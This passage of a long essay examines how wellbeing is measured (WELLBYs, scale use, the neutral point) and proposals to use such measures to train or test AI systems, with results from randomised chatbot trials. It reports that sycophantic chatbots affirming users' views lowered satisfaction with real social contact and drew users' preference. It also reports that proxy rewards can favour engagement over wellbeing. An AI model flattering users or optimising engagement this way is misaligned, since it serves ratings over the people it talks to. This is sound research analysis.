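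Squaring a scale from 0 to 10 gives an unevenness of 0.19. The rescaling that put group B ahead of group A is therefore only slightly more uneven than an average respondent's scale. But the unevenness follows no common pattern across people, so the errors may partly cancel out in a large group.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 papers in leading economics journals and looked for spacings that would change the results.

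| Result | With spacing about as uneven as people report | With any spacing that keeps the order |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates that could change direction | about 25% | about 60% |
| Statistically significant main estimates that could lose significance | 15% | 24% |
| Non-significant main estimates that could become significant | 30% | 60% |

Almost none of the main estimates that were significant at the 5% level could change direction under a plausible spacing between scores. But about 85% of results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose their significance. In a 2025 version of the study, Kaiser and Lepinteur called statistical inference "unreliable" even when the spacing was only modestly uneven. The newer version is more reassuring only about highly significant results.

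This problem also affects research on other subjects. Changing the spacing between response options, while keeping their order, could reverse 41% of estimates about wellbeing in the top five economics journals, compared with 58% of those about trust and 56% of those about attitudes to risk.

Bond and Lang were therefore right that the order of the answers does not settle most questions, but the best-supported findings about what makes people more or less satisfied are probably right about the direction of the effect. This is less helpful for WELLBYs, which also depend on the effect's size. If the steps between answers are assumed to be equal, American data from 1.2 million interviews imply that someone on a median income would need an extra $226,000 a year to make up for being unemployed. Under plausible alternative spacings, the figure ranges from $186,000 to $312,000. An official can be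 fairly confident that unemployment is bad for people, but much less confident that preventing it does twice as much good as some other programme.

### Whether people use the scale alike

In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) measured differences in how people use rating scales by asking calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. In one, respondents rated how dark a circle was from 0 to 100. In others, they read a vignette, a short description of a situation such as having a good or bad memory, and rated it as if it were part of their own lives.

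The main sample consisted of 3,358 American online workers who passed quality checks. They answered 33 questions about their own wellbeing and 18 calibration questions, half of them visual and half vignettes. The calibration questions came in sets of three, with a low, a medium and a high case. Benjamin and colleagues found that two numbers describe a person's scale use fairly well:

reported score = shift + (stretch × score on the common scale)

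The common scale is the one the average respondent uses. Suppose the average respondent rates three circles 30, 50 and 70. Dana rates them 40, 60 and 80, so she adds 10 to everything. Eli rates them 20, 50 and 80, so he places everything 1.5 times as far from 50. If Dana and Eli both rate their lives 80, both ratings convert to 70 on the common scale.

If a programme then improves both their lives by 10 points on the common scale, Dana's answer rises by 10 and Eli's by 15. A plain sum therefore gives Eli's improvement one and a half times the weight of Dana's. An AI developer who added up users' satisfaction ratings would weight their improvements unequally in the same way.

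In practice, a few calibration questions give too noisy an estimate to correct one person's score reliably. Benjamin and colleagues instead corrected averages, measures of inequality and the relationships between wellbeing and things like income or marriage. The effect varied a great deal:

- Relationships between life satisfaction and people's characteristics hardly changed.
- Several relationships with anxiety did change. People use the scale more similarly around 70, where the average for life satisfaction lies, than around 55, where the average for freedom from anxiety lies.
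- Inequality in wellbeing, measured by its variance, fell by more than half once they removed differences in scale use and random errors in people's answers.

Age, income, education and similar characteristics explained only 7% of the variation in people's shifts and 14% in their stretches. Most differences in scale use are therefore between people in the same group, so they are less of a problem for comparing large groups than for comparing individuals.

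At the 2026 workshop, Daniel Benjamin presented a larger correction, based on new results from a representative American panel of about 10,000 people. This time the vignettes were about life satisfaction itself.

| Characteristic | Link with life satisfaction (0 to 100), uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Log of income | 3.65 | 5.93 |
| Being unemployed | −5.83 | −7.21 |
| Being married | 5.21 | 5.47 |

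The correction raised the income coefficient by more than 60%. People with higher incomes had evidently rated the same vignettes lower, so their raw answers made them look less satisfied than they were. The uncorrected coefficients imply that someone would need nearly five times their income to make up for being unemployed, and the corrected ones imply about 3.4 times (assuming natural logarithms). Ori Heffetz, one of Benjamin's co-authors, told the workshop that the correction could change the price of unemployment by a factor of five. These coefficients imply a much smaller change, so his figure presumably comes from a different calculation.

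Calibration questions about circles show everyone practically the same thing, but a person who rates circles generously may not rate life generously. A vignette about life satisfaction is closer to the subject, but respondents have to fill in what it leaves out. For example, a rich reader might picture the person with savings, while a poor reader pictures them in debt. Benjamin replied that this invalidates the method only if readers ignore the vignette completely and rate their own lives instead.

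The best evidence for the corrections comes from questions with a known answer. When people rated their own height on a scale, correcting the ratings raised their correlation with actual height from 0.49 to 0.60. For weight, the correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.51.

Some people use the scale in ways that a shift and a stretch cannot describe. Barrington-Leigh (2024) studied people who use only a few round values, such as 0, 5 and 10. Less educated people do this more often. Analyses that ignore this make education seem to do little for life satisfaction, or even to reduce it, and understate how much extra income improves it. In the draft *Does life-satisfaction inequality measure societal inequality?*, Barrington-Leigh (2026) argued that the same habit distorts comparisons of inequality between countries.

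### Telling adaptation from a change of scale

Suppose a man rates his life 7 before he loses a leg, 4 soon afterwards and 6 two years later. He may really have adapted, or he may now use the scale differently. The same ambiguity affects the council's club and any other programme that changes what people expect from life.

Researchers could ask him to rate the same vignettes in each survey. If his ratings rise by one point between the second and third surveys, about half of his two-point recovery probably comes from a change of scale. If his ratings stay the same, the recovery is more likely to be real. The method could still mislead, because losing a leg could also change how he imagines the lives in the vignettes.

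Kaiser suggested also asking people to recall how satisfied they used to be. If the man now says he was at 3 just after the accident, but he answered 4 at the time, his standards may have changed or his memory may be wrong. Kimball proposed asking people about something measurable, such as their height, in ordinary units and on a rating scale. An adult's height hardly changes, so if someone later rates it differently, that suggests they are using the scale differently.

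Questions about measurable outcomes could also show whether people give higher scores to please the researchers. Peter Hickman of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, named this possible bias as one of his main doubts about wellbeing surveys.

There is little direct evidence. Bond and Lang compared the British survey answers people aged 16 to 60 gave in years when they were disabled with those they gave in years when they were not. The answers did not fit the assumption that people used the seven-point scale the same way in both. In their disabled years, people seemed to need less satisfaction to choose the top answers, so raw scores understate the harm of disability and overstate how fully people adapt to it.

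That result depends on the bell-curve assumption, and the survey had too few long-term disabled people for Bond and Lang to follow each person's adaptation. To compare the two sets of answers, they also had to fix the two lowest boundaries between answers at the same values in both. If disability lowered every boundary by the same amount, the change would wrongly appear as extra happiness.

Tests found similar signs of changing standards for marriage, for having children and across the years of a European survey. But a large survey can detect very small differences, so these tests do not show how much of a typical gain comes from a change in how people use the scale.

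Benjamin and colleagues found that about half of the variation in people's shifts and nearly 90% of the variation in their stretches persisted for around seven weeks. That suggests people use the scale fairly consistently in ordinary life, but it is little evidence of what happens after an amputation or a course of therapy. Kaiser told the workshop that "we know nothing about interventions". A randomised trial doesn't solve the problem, because it ensures only that the groups use the scale alike at the start. If therapy changes people's standards, it will do so only in the treated group.

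The error can be in either direction. *Shifts in subjective well being scales* gives the example of someone at 8 out of 10 who learns from experience that life can be far better than they had thought. They may then give a lower score even though their life has not got worse. Kaiser thinks trials should routinely include checks, and said that Benjamin's method needs at least two vignettes.

### The score at which a longer life is better

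To value extra years of life in WELLBYs, an analyst needs a neutral point, the score at which life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The neutral point matters a great deal for a malaria programme that saves children's lives, but not for the council's club, which does not change how long its members live.

Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, set out the usual calculation. Without discounting or the grief of relatives, it is:

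WELLBYs from saving a life = (life satisfaction − neutral point) × years gained

Suppose a charity can either save one person, who would live another 30 years, or treat 90 people for depression, each of whom would gain one point of life satisfaction for a year.

| Neutral point | Saving someone who would be at 7 | Saving someone who would be at 4 | Treating 90 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
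| 2 | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| 5 | 60 | −30 | 90 |

If the neutral point is 2, the charity should save the person at 7, but it should treat depression rather than save the person at 4. If the neutral point is 5, it should treat depression in both cases, and saving the person at 4 counts as a harm. Hickman thought the key question for a funder choosing between saving lives and improving them was probably how bad death is.

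Surveys have not settled where the neutral point should be. Dupret and Plant, both of the Happier Lives Institute, collected eight estimates, five of them unpublished.

| What researchers asked about | Neutral point | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| When life becomes worse than dying | 0.56 | 70 in Ghana and Kenya |
| When life is no longer worth living | 1.26 | 79 in the UK |
| Time trade-offs | 2.00 | 75 in the UK |
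| Policies that save people from dying | 2.39 | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK |
| When they would rather be alive than dead | 2.49 | 35, probably in the UK |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 2.54 | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 5.30 | 128 in the UK |
| The minimum acceptable for living another year | 6.05 | 101, probably in the UK |

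The wording greatly affects the estimate, since the Happier Lives Institute's own pilot survey produced both 1.26 and 5.30. The average of all eight estimates is 2.82, or 2.58 if larger samples count for more, but one survey of 1,800 people supplies two of the estimates and nearly 90% of the weight in the second average. Dupret and Plant recommend showing how the results change with different neutral points. That is more honest than choosing the average, but a charity still has to decide how to spend its money.

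Theoretical arguments don't settle where the neutral point lies either. A neutral point of 5 seems natural because it is the middle of the scale, where someone is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, but many people score below 5, and most of them presumably want to go on living. A neutral point of 0 avoids counting their lives as bad, but it implies that even a life of constant agony can't be bad for the person living it. Dupret and Plant regard any number in between as somewhat arbitrary.

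The neutral point, the score above which life is worth continuing, may depend on what wellbeing is. For a hedonist, life is worth continuing if it contains more happiness than unhappiness, so the neutral point on a happiness scale could well be 5. If wellbeing is a person's own judgment of their life, people could perhaps choose their own neutral points. Someone at 4 who wants to live would then set theirs below 4, and saving them would count as a benefit. This would avoid counting it as a loss to keep a willing patient alive, a result that critics of negative health weights object to. But it would also make one person's extra year worth more than another's merely because they had chosen a lower neutral point.

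### What life satisfaction leaves out

Even if researchers solved all these problems, people might want more from life than to be satisfied with it. Economists have tested this with stated-choice studies, which ask people to choose between imaginary situations. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones asked people which of two options they would choose and which would bring them greater wellbeing. One choice was between a well-paid job that leaves less time for sleep and a lower-paid one that leaves more. People's two answers usually matched. When they differed, the reasons included people's sense of purpose, their control over their lives, their family's happiness and their social status.

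For *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Szembrot had about 4,600 Americans choose between combinations of changes in different parts of their lives. Happiness and life satisfaction mattered a great deal, but so did family, health, security, freedom and living by their values.

Supporters of the WELLBY can reply that life satisfaction already includes these things, because someone who values freedom can take it into account when answering. Life-satisfaction scores also reflect harms that health measures may underrate. Samuel Dupret told the workshop that, in European survey data on 16 conditions, depression was associated with a loss of more than one point of life satisfaction, and that mental illness ranked worse by life satisfaction than by disability weights.

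This reply is incomplete, because some people in the 2012 study chose an option that they expected to bring them less wellbeing. They may have predicted badly, which is one reason the Treasury uses life satisfaction. They may also have been thinking of someone else. A mother who takes a duller job to be near her sick son cares about more than her own wellbeing, but her choice doesn't show that a satisfaction score mismeasures it. Concern for others explains choosing family happiness well, but it explains choosing purpose or control over one's life less well, because these are plausibly good for the person who has them.

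One alternative is to ask about many parts of life separately and combine the answers using weights from stated choices. People are more likely to understand narrower questions in the same way. Heffetz pointed out that everyone probably means the same thing by leg pain, while people can interpret a question about their whole life very differently. But the combined index would need its own value set, and respondents who have always been free and secure would have to imagine how much freedom and security are worth to people who lack them.

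## Who proposes wellbeing measures as AI objectives, and what would be optimised?

AI developers could use a measure of wellbeing during training, so that a system learns to do whatever raises the measure. They could also use it to test a finished model, much as they test models on medical knowledge. After release, a company or government could use it to find out whether the system has made people's lives better, which is roughly how the UK Treasury uses the WELLBY.

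A flawed wellbeing measure does more damage in training than in testing, because training on it produces a system whose behaviour fits the flaw, while testing with it produces a misleading score. Most proposals so far are for testing models or judging their effects. The researchers who propose the most explicit formula for training say it is not ready for that purpose.

### Return on flourishing

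The most ambitious proposal comes from Ruan and Teubner, of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, and Bremen, of the advisory firm WTW, in *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026). They want flourishing, a state in which all aspects of a person's life and surroundings are good, to become a main test of whether AI has succeeded. They divide it into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. Spiritual wellbeing covers meaning and hope, with or without religion, and planetary wellbeing covers the state of the natural world.

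They would measure each dimension with surveys and with existing records, such as sickness absence, household debt and air quality. They want the records because surveys are too slow for companies that are adopting AI quickly. They acknowledge that records can be ambiguous. If more employees use a counselling service, more of them may be in distress, or it may have become easier to get an appointment.

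The total is a weighted sum:

F = (ω₁ × physical) + (ω₂ × emotional) + ... + (ω₆ × planetary)

The six weights add up to 1 and are supposed to represent society's priorities, but Ruan and colleagues do not propose any values for them. They also use ω for the weight given to each person, which would let an analyst count gains to worse-off people more heavily. They present the formula above as an expanded form of the sum across people, but it contains no weights for people, so it is unclear how an analyst would apply both sets at once.

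Return on flourishing is the change in this total divided by the resources spent:

return on flourishing = (F later − F earlier) / cost

This looks like the inverse of cost per WELLBY. The council's club for isolated people cost £2 million and produced 300 WELLBYs, so its return was 0.15 WELLBYs per £1,000. But a WELLBY total includes how long a gain lasts, while this formula only compares wellbeing on two dates, so a gain that disappears a week after the second survey counts as much as one that lasts for years. Ruan and colleagues also say that an intervention should be compared with what would have happened without it. The formula leaves this out, so the members' recovery would raise the club's return even if they would have recovered anyway.

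For training AI systems, they propose this objective:

R = αΠ + βF

Π stands for what companies already pursue, such as profit, engagement or output, and α and β are weights. Ruan and colleagues expect β to approach 1 if AI makes goods abundant, so that flourishing becomes the dominant goal. But a β near 1 would make flourishing dominant only if α also fell, or if profit and flourishing were measured on comparable scales, and they specify neither.

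Suppose the maker of a companion app scores engagement and flourishing from 0 to 100 and combines them into a reward, R, with a weight of 0.5 on each. One design scores 80 for engagement and 50 for flourishing, so R = 65. Another scores 50 and 70, so R = 60. Training on R would favour the first design, although it is worse for the people who use it.

### Safeguards that the formula leaves out

The weighted sum also lets gains in one part of a person's life offset losses in another. Suppose the six weights are equal and an employer introduces an AI tool. Staff gain 18 points of financial wellbeing, 6 of physical and 3 of emotional, but lose 15 points of relational wellbeing because they now work alone. The total rises by (18 + 6 + 3 − 15) / 6 = 2 points, so the return on flourishing is positive.

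Ruan and colleagues do not want such a result to count as a success. They would normally approve or expand the use of an AI system only if it met five conditions:

- Its return is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise.
- No important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance.
- No group suffers an unacceptable loss.
- The result holds up under different weights, measures and periods.
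- No feasible alternative does better.

If the staff's relational wellbeing fell from 60 to 45 and the threshold was 50, the tool would fail. If it fell from 90 to 75, the tool would pass the threshold condition, although the staff had lost just as much. The tool might still fail the condition on unacceptable losses, depending on which losses someone had decided were unacceptable.

These safeguards could work for decisions that people make slowly. Ruan and colleagues imagine a company that introduces AI in stages over twelve months, affecting about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers feel less secure and find less meaning in their work. The managers then have to redesign the jobs before going further.

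A training process has no such pause, and R contains none of the five conditions, so a system trained on R would choose the option with the extra 2 points and lonelier staff. To build the safeguards in, developers would have to maximise R subject to a minimum for every dimension and a maximum loss for every group, and they would need data on every dimension and group during training. Ruan and colleagues present return on flourishing "not as a ready-made universal reward function" but as a way to structure decisions, and say it still needs calibrated weights and field trials. For now, it is best understood as a proposal for judging the effects of AI.

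### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for finished models and applies it to 28 of them. The test's 1,229 questions cover seven areas: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. More than three quarters of the questions have a correct answer, such as those about anatomy or world religions. The rest ask for advice, for example on how to tell whether one is becoming too isolated.

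Other AI models grade the advice. Each judge plays an expert in one area and answers 25 yes-or-no questions about the response. A response gets 5 points for agreeing with at least three quarters of the principles of flourishing in that area, 2 for showing more compassion than a trained professional would, and 1 if it would plausibly increase lasting wellbeing. It loses 100 points if it would promote harmful behaviour. The researchers multiply the total by 100 / 32.5 to get a score out of 100, and treat anything below zero as zero. (The positive weights they published add up to 30.25, so a response that met every criterion would get only 93.)

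Judges can also grade advice from outside their own area. An answer about retirement savings may earn marks for relationships if it suggests talking to one's family. A model therefore gets three scores in each area: one for factual questions, one for advice in that area, and one for relevant advice in answers about other areas.

Hilliard and colleagues combine these three scores, and then the seven areas, with a geometric mean. Instead of adding n scores and dividing by n, they multiply the scores and take the nth root. OpenAI's o3, the highest-scoring model, got 87 for character, 79 for relationships, 43 for faith, 88 for finances, 68 for happiness, 66 for meaning and 83 for health:

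(87 × 79 × 43 × 88 × 68 × 66 × 83)^(1/7) = 72

An ordinary average would be 73, so the choice of method makes little difference to o3's overall score, even with its weak score for faith. The difference grows quickly as the lowest score approaches zero.

| o3's score for faith | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 43 (actual) | 73 | 72 |
| 10 | 69 | 58 |
| 1 | 67 | 42 |
| 0 | 67 | 0 |

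The geometric mean therefore works as Hilliard and colleagues intended when a model is disastrous in one area. But their claim that models cannot make up for poor performance in one area with excellence in another is too strong. If o3's health score halved and its faith score doubled, its overall score would stay the same.

A geometric mean also needs a meaningful zero. If one model scores 40 and 92 on two tests and another scores 60 on both, their geometric means are 60.7 and 60, so the uneven model is slightly ahead. If guessing alone would earn 25 on each test, one might reasonably subtract 25 from every score. The geometric means then become 31.7 and 35, and the even model is ahead. An ordinary average would put the uneven model first both times. For a similar reason, health economists have to decide where "dead" belongs on their scale.

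Six of the seven areas come from research at Harvard led by Tyler VanderWeele, who regards a religious community as a route to flourishing and not as a component of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith as a separate area, citing the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. The company Gloo directed the work. Adding faith lowers every model's overall score, since the models averaged 35 for faith and 60 overall. Without it, o3 would get 78. The grading also gives a point to advice that strongly encourages or persuades users to act in line with an area, which an atheist might well regard as a fault when the area is faith.

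The judges may not be able to tell good advice from bad. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models tested, answered 23% of the factual health questions correctly, compared with 78% for o3. Yet the judges gave its health advice 88 out of 100, close to o3's 92. Knowing anatomy differs from giving good advice, but such a large gap in factual knowledge suggests that the judges rewarded a caring tone more than sound content. Hilliard and colleagues plan to compare their judges with human experts. They also note that one judge, GPT-4o mini, comes from the same company as the top-ranked model.

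No model reached the target score of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is a poor guide to current systems. Newer models could score much higher without improving anyone's life, because the benchmark grades text. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that finding out whether advice helps people flourish would require following those people over time.

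### The case against a single target

Laukkonen and colleagues want AI systems to support flourishing but object to treating it as one quantity to maximise. They think safety training mainly teaches models to avoid bad behaviour, which leaves a wide range of behaviour that is harmless but does little good. Their "positive alignment" would give models something to aim for within that range. There would be more than one aim, because what makes a life good varies with culture, circumstances and stage of life.

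Laukkonen and colleagues would let people and communities choose what an AI system should pursue, to guard against paternalism. One person might want an assistant that only follows instructions, while another might authorise one to hold her to her long-term goals. They see this authorisation as what distinguishes guidance from imposition.

Their proposal handles some cases better than any fixed set of weights could. A monk and a mother of four can ask for different things, and neither has to accept an average of the two. But someone still has to decide how to weigh one interest against another. Suppose the man who stays up with an interactive story tells his assistant on Sunday to stop at midnight, and on Tuesday at two in the morning tells it to carry on. Both are his own choices, so to act on either, the assistant needs a view about which better represents what he wants from his life. Its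 developers also have to prefer some answers to others during training, and those preferences imply trade-offs between rest and enjoyment even if nobody writes them down. New Zealand's ministers face the same difficulty when they use separate indicators to decide whether to build a motorway.

### A standard for impact assessment

The engineers' association IEEE took a more procedural approach, with a recommended practice for assessing how AI affects wellbeing. Schiff and Ayesh (2020), in *IEEE 7010*, introduced it as one of the first international standards on the social and ethical implications of AI. IEEE (2020) lists it as an active standard based on wellbeing indices that researchers already use.

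Developers first consider how their system might affect people, then consult users and others with a stake in it, then collect data. They repeat these steps as the system changes. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) describes twelve domains that they should consider, including health, work, community, culture and the environment. For example, a developer who decides that the environment is a concern might track air pollution. If a delivery company's routing software sent more vans past a school, the company could discover the problem by tracking pollution, but not by surveying customer satisfaction. IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* is meant to continue this work.

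The process helps developers notice a system's effects, but it does not include a way to decide what to do when the system improves one domain of wellbeing and harms another. It also relies on developers to choose indicators that could embarrass them.

### What AI companies' researchers have published

Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the positive alignment paper, so the idea has support inside the leading companies. Two of these companies have also studied how chatbots affect users. OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab on a four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), sets out the questions the researchers registered in advance, which covered loneliness, time spent with other people,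 emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied models that adapt to individual users. They discussed the worry that personalised technology may increase engagement without the extra time being well spent, and measured whether people felt closer to the model and relied on it more.

These research papers do not commit the companies to training on such outcomes. They also focus on possible harms. A user who is no lonelier or more dependent after a month with a chatbot could still be no more satisfied with her life.

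### How the proposals answer the four choices

Each proposal has to settle what to describe, who values it, where to anchor the scale and how to add it up.

| Proposal | What it describes | Who values it | Anchor | How it adds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return on flourishing | Six dimensions of life, from surveys and records | Stakeholders, through a process still to be designed | None specified, only change since an earlier date | Weighted sum, with separate safeguards |
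| Flourishing AI Benchmark | The text of a model's answers | The researchers set the weights and AI judges apply them | Zero for a harmful or useless answer | Geometric mean |
| Positive alignment | Whatever users and communities count as flourishing | Users and communities | None | Rejects a single total |
| IEEE 7010 | Twelve domains affected by a system | Developers, after consulting those affected | Each indicator has its own scale | Separate indicators |

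Unlike QALY value sets, neither of the two proposals with a formula takes its weights from a representative survey. The benchmark's weights are published, so a critic can object that strengthening someone's relationships earns 1 point while agreeing with the experts' principles earns up to 9. The weights for return on flourishing have not been chosen, so critics have no numbers to dispute yet.

The company trials use established questionnaires to assess people rather than text, but they do not combine the results into a single score. Someone would still have to decide how much loneliness to accept in exchange for, say, better advice about work.

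### The attribution problem

The Treasury can wait two years to find out whether a club has made its members more satisfied. AI training needs feedback much sooner, and a reward model scores one answer at a time. Even if everyone agreed on a measure of wellbeing, developers would still have to work out how much each answer had contributed to it.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot 1,000 questions in a year, about recipes, her landlord and a lump in her breast, and her life satisfaction rises from 6 to 7. Most of the rise may be due to a new job. A trial with a comparison group might show that chatbots raised their users' satisfaction by 0.1 points on average, but it could not show which answers were responsible. Dividing the 0.1 points equally would give each answer 0.0001 points, so a recipe would get as much credit as the advice to see a doctor about the lump.

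One could try to test answers individually, but the numbers soon become impossible. A standard rule of thumb gives the size of trial needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

people per group = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, a trial that compares two versions of a chatbot needs about 6,400 people per group to detect a difference of 0.1 points. If a single answer changes life satisfaction by 0.001 points on average, a trial needs 64 million people per group to detect the effect, and a developer would have to run a separate trial for every answer. Measuring wellbeing before the trial as well as after it would reduce these numbers, but not nearly enough to make testing every answer practical.

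Developers could use trials to choose between whole models. This is much more practical, and close to how public officials compare two programmes. But a trial takes weeks or months to produce a single result, by which time the company may have released a new model, and the result does not show developers which behaviour to change.

They could also train a model to predict people's later wellbeing from their conversations and use its predictions as the reward. This would give each answer a score, but the score would be a proxy, and its usefulness would depend on whether the model had learned what causes wellbeing or only what correlates with it. The benchmark's judges, by contrast, have no follow-up data and guess whether an answer would increase lasting wellbeing.

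### What trials have been able to measure

Several randomised trials have followed chatbot users for days or weeks. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested a single conversation about health, work or relationships. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games.

Other researchers varied how the model behaved. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to befriend people. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested a sycophantic chatbot, one that affirmed whatever users thought.

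| Trial | People and length | What the researchers varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 people, one 20-minute conversation, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | Advice on a personal problem, or a chat about hobbies | Advice left people feeling slightly worse at first, with no difference at follow-up |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, four weeks | Text or voice, and the type of topic | People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent |
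| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Three weeks, at least 10 minutes a day | A companion chatbot or word games | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 people, four weeks | How strongly the model sought a relationship, and the topic | Friendlier models did not improve emotional or social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 people, three weeks | A sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none | Less satisfaction with real-life social contact than with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7) |
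| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 people, five days | Whether the model knew about the user | Repeated use changed how people saw the model more than personalisation did |

The trials show that researchers can measure effects on people's lives at a reasonable cost, but most of the trials compare one kind of chatbot use with another. Everyone in the OpenAI and MIT trial used ChatGPT, so although loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, Fang and colleagues point out that the season or the holidays might explain this. The link between heavy use and loneliness also doesn't show that the chatbot made people lonely, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum of five minutes, and lonely people may have talked for longer.

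Students often feel worse as a term goes on, so an app might help them by slowing the decline. A comparison group can show this benefit even when wellbeing falls. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial of a wellbeing app for US college students. The trial was designed to distinguish a slower decline from an improvement.

**Small effects could still matter.** Kirk and colleagues estimated that relationship-seeking models changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations compared with relationship-avoiding ones, with a margin of 0.05 either way. That is fairly precise for one trial. But if the same estimate applied to life satisfaction, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin would allow for a gain or loss of up to 0.1 points per person. Across 100 million users, that would be 10 million WELLBYs a year. A trial of this size could therefore miss a large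 total benefit or harm.

Ibrahim and colleagues found a loss of 0.19 points in social satisfaction, an effect that is easier to see but harder to value. An official could not convert it into WELLBYs without knowing how much it affects overall life satisfaction. The researchers had preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, and they found no difference between the chatbots in people's emotional wellbeing or in how much time people spent with others. The conversations were also about decisions of doubtful wisdom, such as ending a friendship, where flattery was most likely to matter.

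**Whether people follow advice is a poor measure of whether it helps them.** About 76% of the people who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o told Luettgau and colleagues that they had followed its advice, and they reported larger gains in wellbeing than those who had not. A model trained to predict wellbeing from these data might learn to favour advice that people are likely to follow. But people who had only talked about their hobbies showed the same pattern, and as a group they were doing just as well at follow-up. People who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better.

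**People's ratings of chatbots also differ from the chatbots' effects on their wellbeing.** In a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot and 55% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and they felt understood. In the first session of Kirk and colleagues' study, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the models that avoided a relationship, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Participants did not find the relationship-seeking models more helpful, and were sadder when conversations with them ended.

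A developer who trained on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people would keep liking a friendly model. Collecting ratings after a month would reduce the error but not remove it, because participants still found the friendlier models more engaging, even though their health was no better for it.

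## What goes wrong when a welfare measure becomes a target?

A drug company that wants a health system to buy its product needs to show a low cost per QALY gained, and it often pays for the analysis that estimates this cost. Decades of published analyses therefore give some idea of what happens to a welfare measure when the people calculating it have a stake in the result.

### Cost-effectiveness studies paid for by companies

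Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, compared 8,192 analyses published between 1976 and 2021. Companies had wholly or partly funded 2,437 of them. About 78% of the company-funded analyses reported a cost below $50,000 per QALY gained, against 65% of the rest. Statisticians often express such a gap as an odds ratio:

(78.1 / 21.9) / (65.4 / 34.6) = 1.9

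Adjusting for disease and study design raised the odds ratio to 2.06. A favourable result was only 1.2 times as likely (78% against 65%), so an odds ratio of 2 should not be read as "twice as likely". An earlier review, *Bias in published cost effectiveness studies* (2006), found similar ratios.

| Cost per QALY gained is below | Odds ratio, 2006 review | Odds ratio, Xie and Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2.1 | not reported |
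| $50,000 | 3.2 | 2.06 |
| $100,000 | 3.3 | 2.95 |
| $150,000 | not reported | 3.34 |

For treatments that worked better than the alternative and cost more, the cost per QALY gained was 33% lower in company-funded analyses than in independent ones. At that rate, a drug that independent analysts would estimate at £45,000 per QALY would be estimated at about £30,000 in a company-funded analysis.

Xie and Zhou found the gap in analyses based on economic models, but no significant gap in those based directly on patients' data from a trial. Companies may fund studies of products they expect to do well, or leave bad results unpublished, but if company-funded products were just better value, the advantage should appear in both kinds of analysis. A modeller has to decide which older studies to use and make assumptions about how long a benefit lasts and what happens after the trial ends. Each choice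 can be defensible even when all of them favour the sponsor. The gap was also present among the studies rated as better quality, so those ratings gave little protection.

Reviews of single diseases show the same pattern, sometimes more strongly. In *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention*, every company-funded study concluded that the sponsor's statin was good value compared with the alternative, even when the alternative was a rival statin. *Reviewing the quality, health benefit and value for money of chemotherapy* found that the benefits of drugs for advanced breast cancer outweighed the costs in 14 of 25 company-funded results and in 1 of 23 other results.

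NICE has an academic group check each company's model, which should catch some of this. Many poorer countries cannot afford their own analyses and rely on published ones.

Comparable evidence about life satisfaction is hard to find, perhaps because few organisations' income has depended on it. A charity paid for each WELLBY it produced could survey its members just after the Christmas party, or fail to follow up those who were doing badly. Members who liked the staff might round their answers up. These are guesses, unlike the documented bias in cost-effectiveness studies.

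### Predicting cost instead of illness

A target can go wrong even when nobody tries to game it. American hospitals use commercial software to identify patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the scores that one widely used program gave 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of an academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for this help, and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

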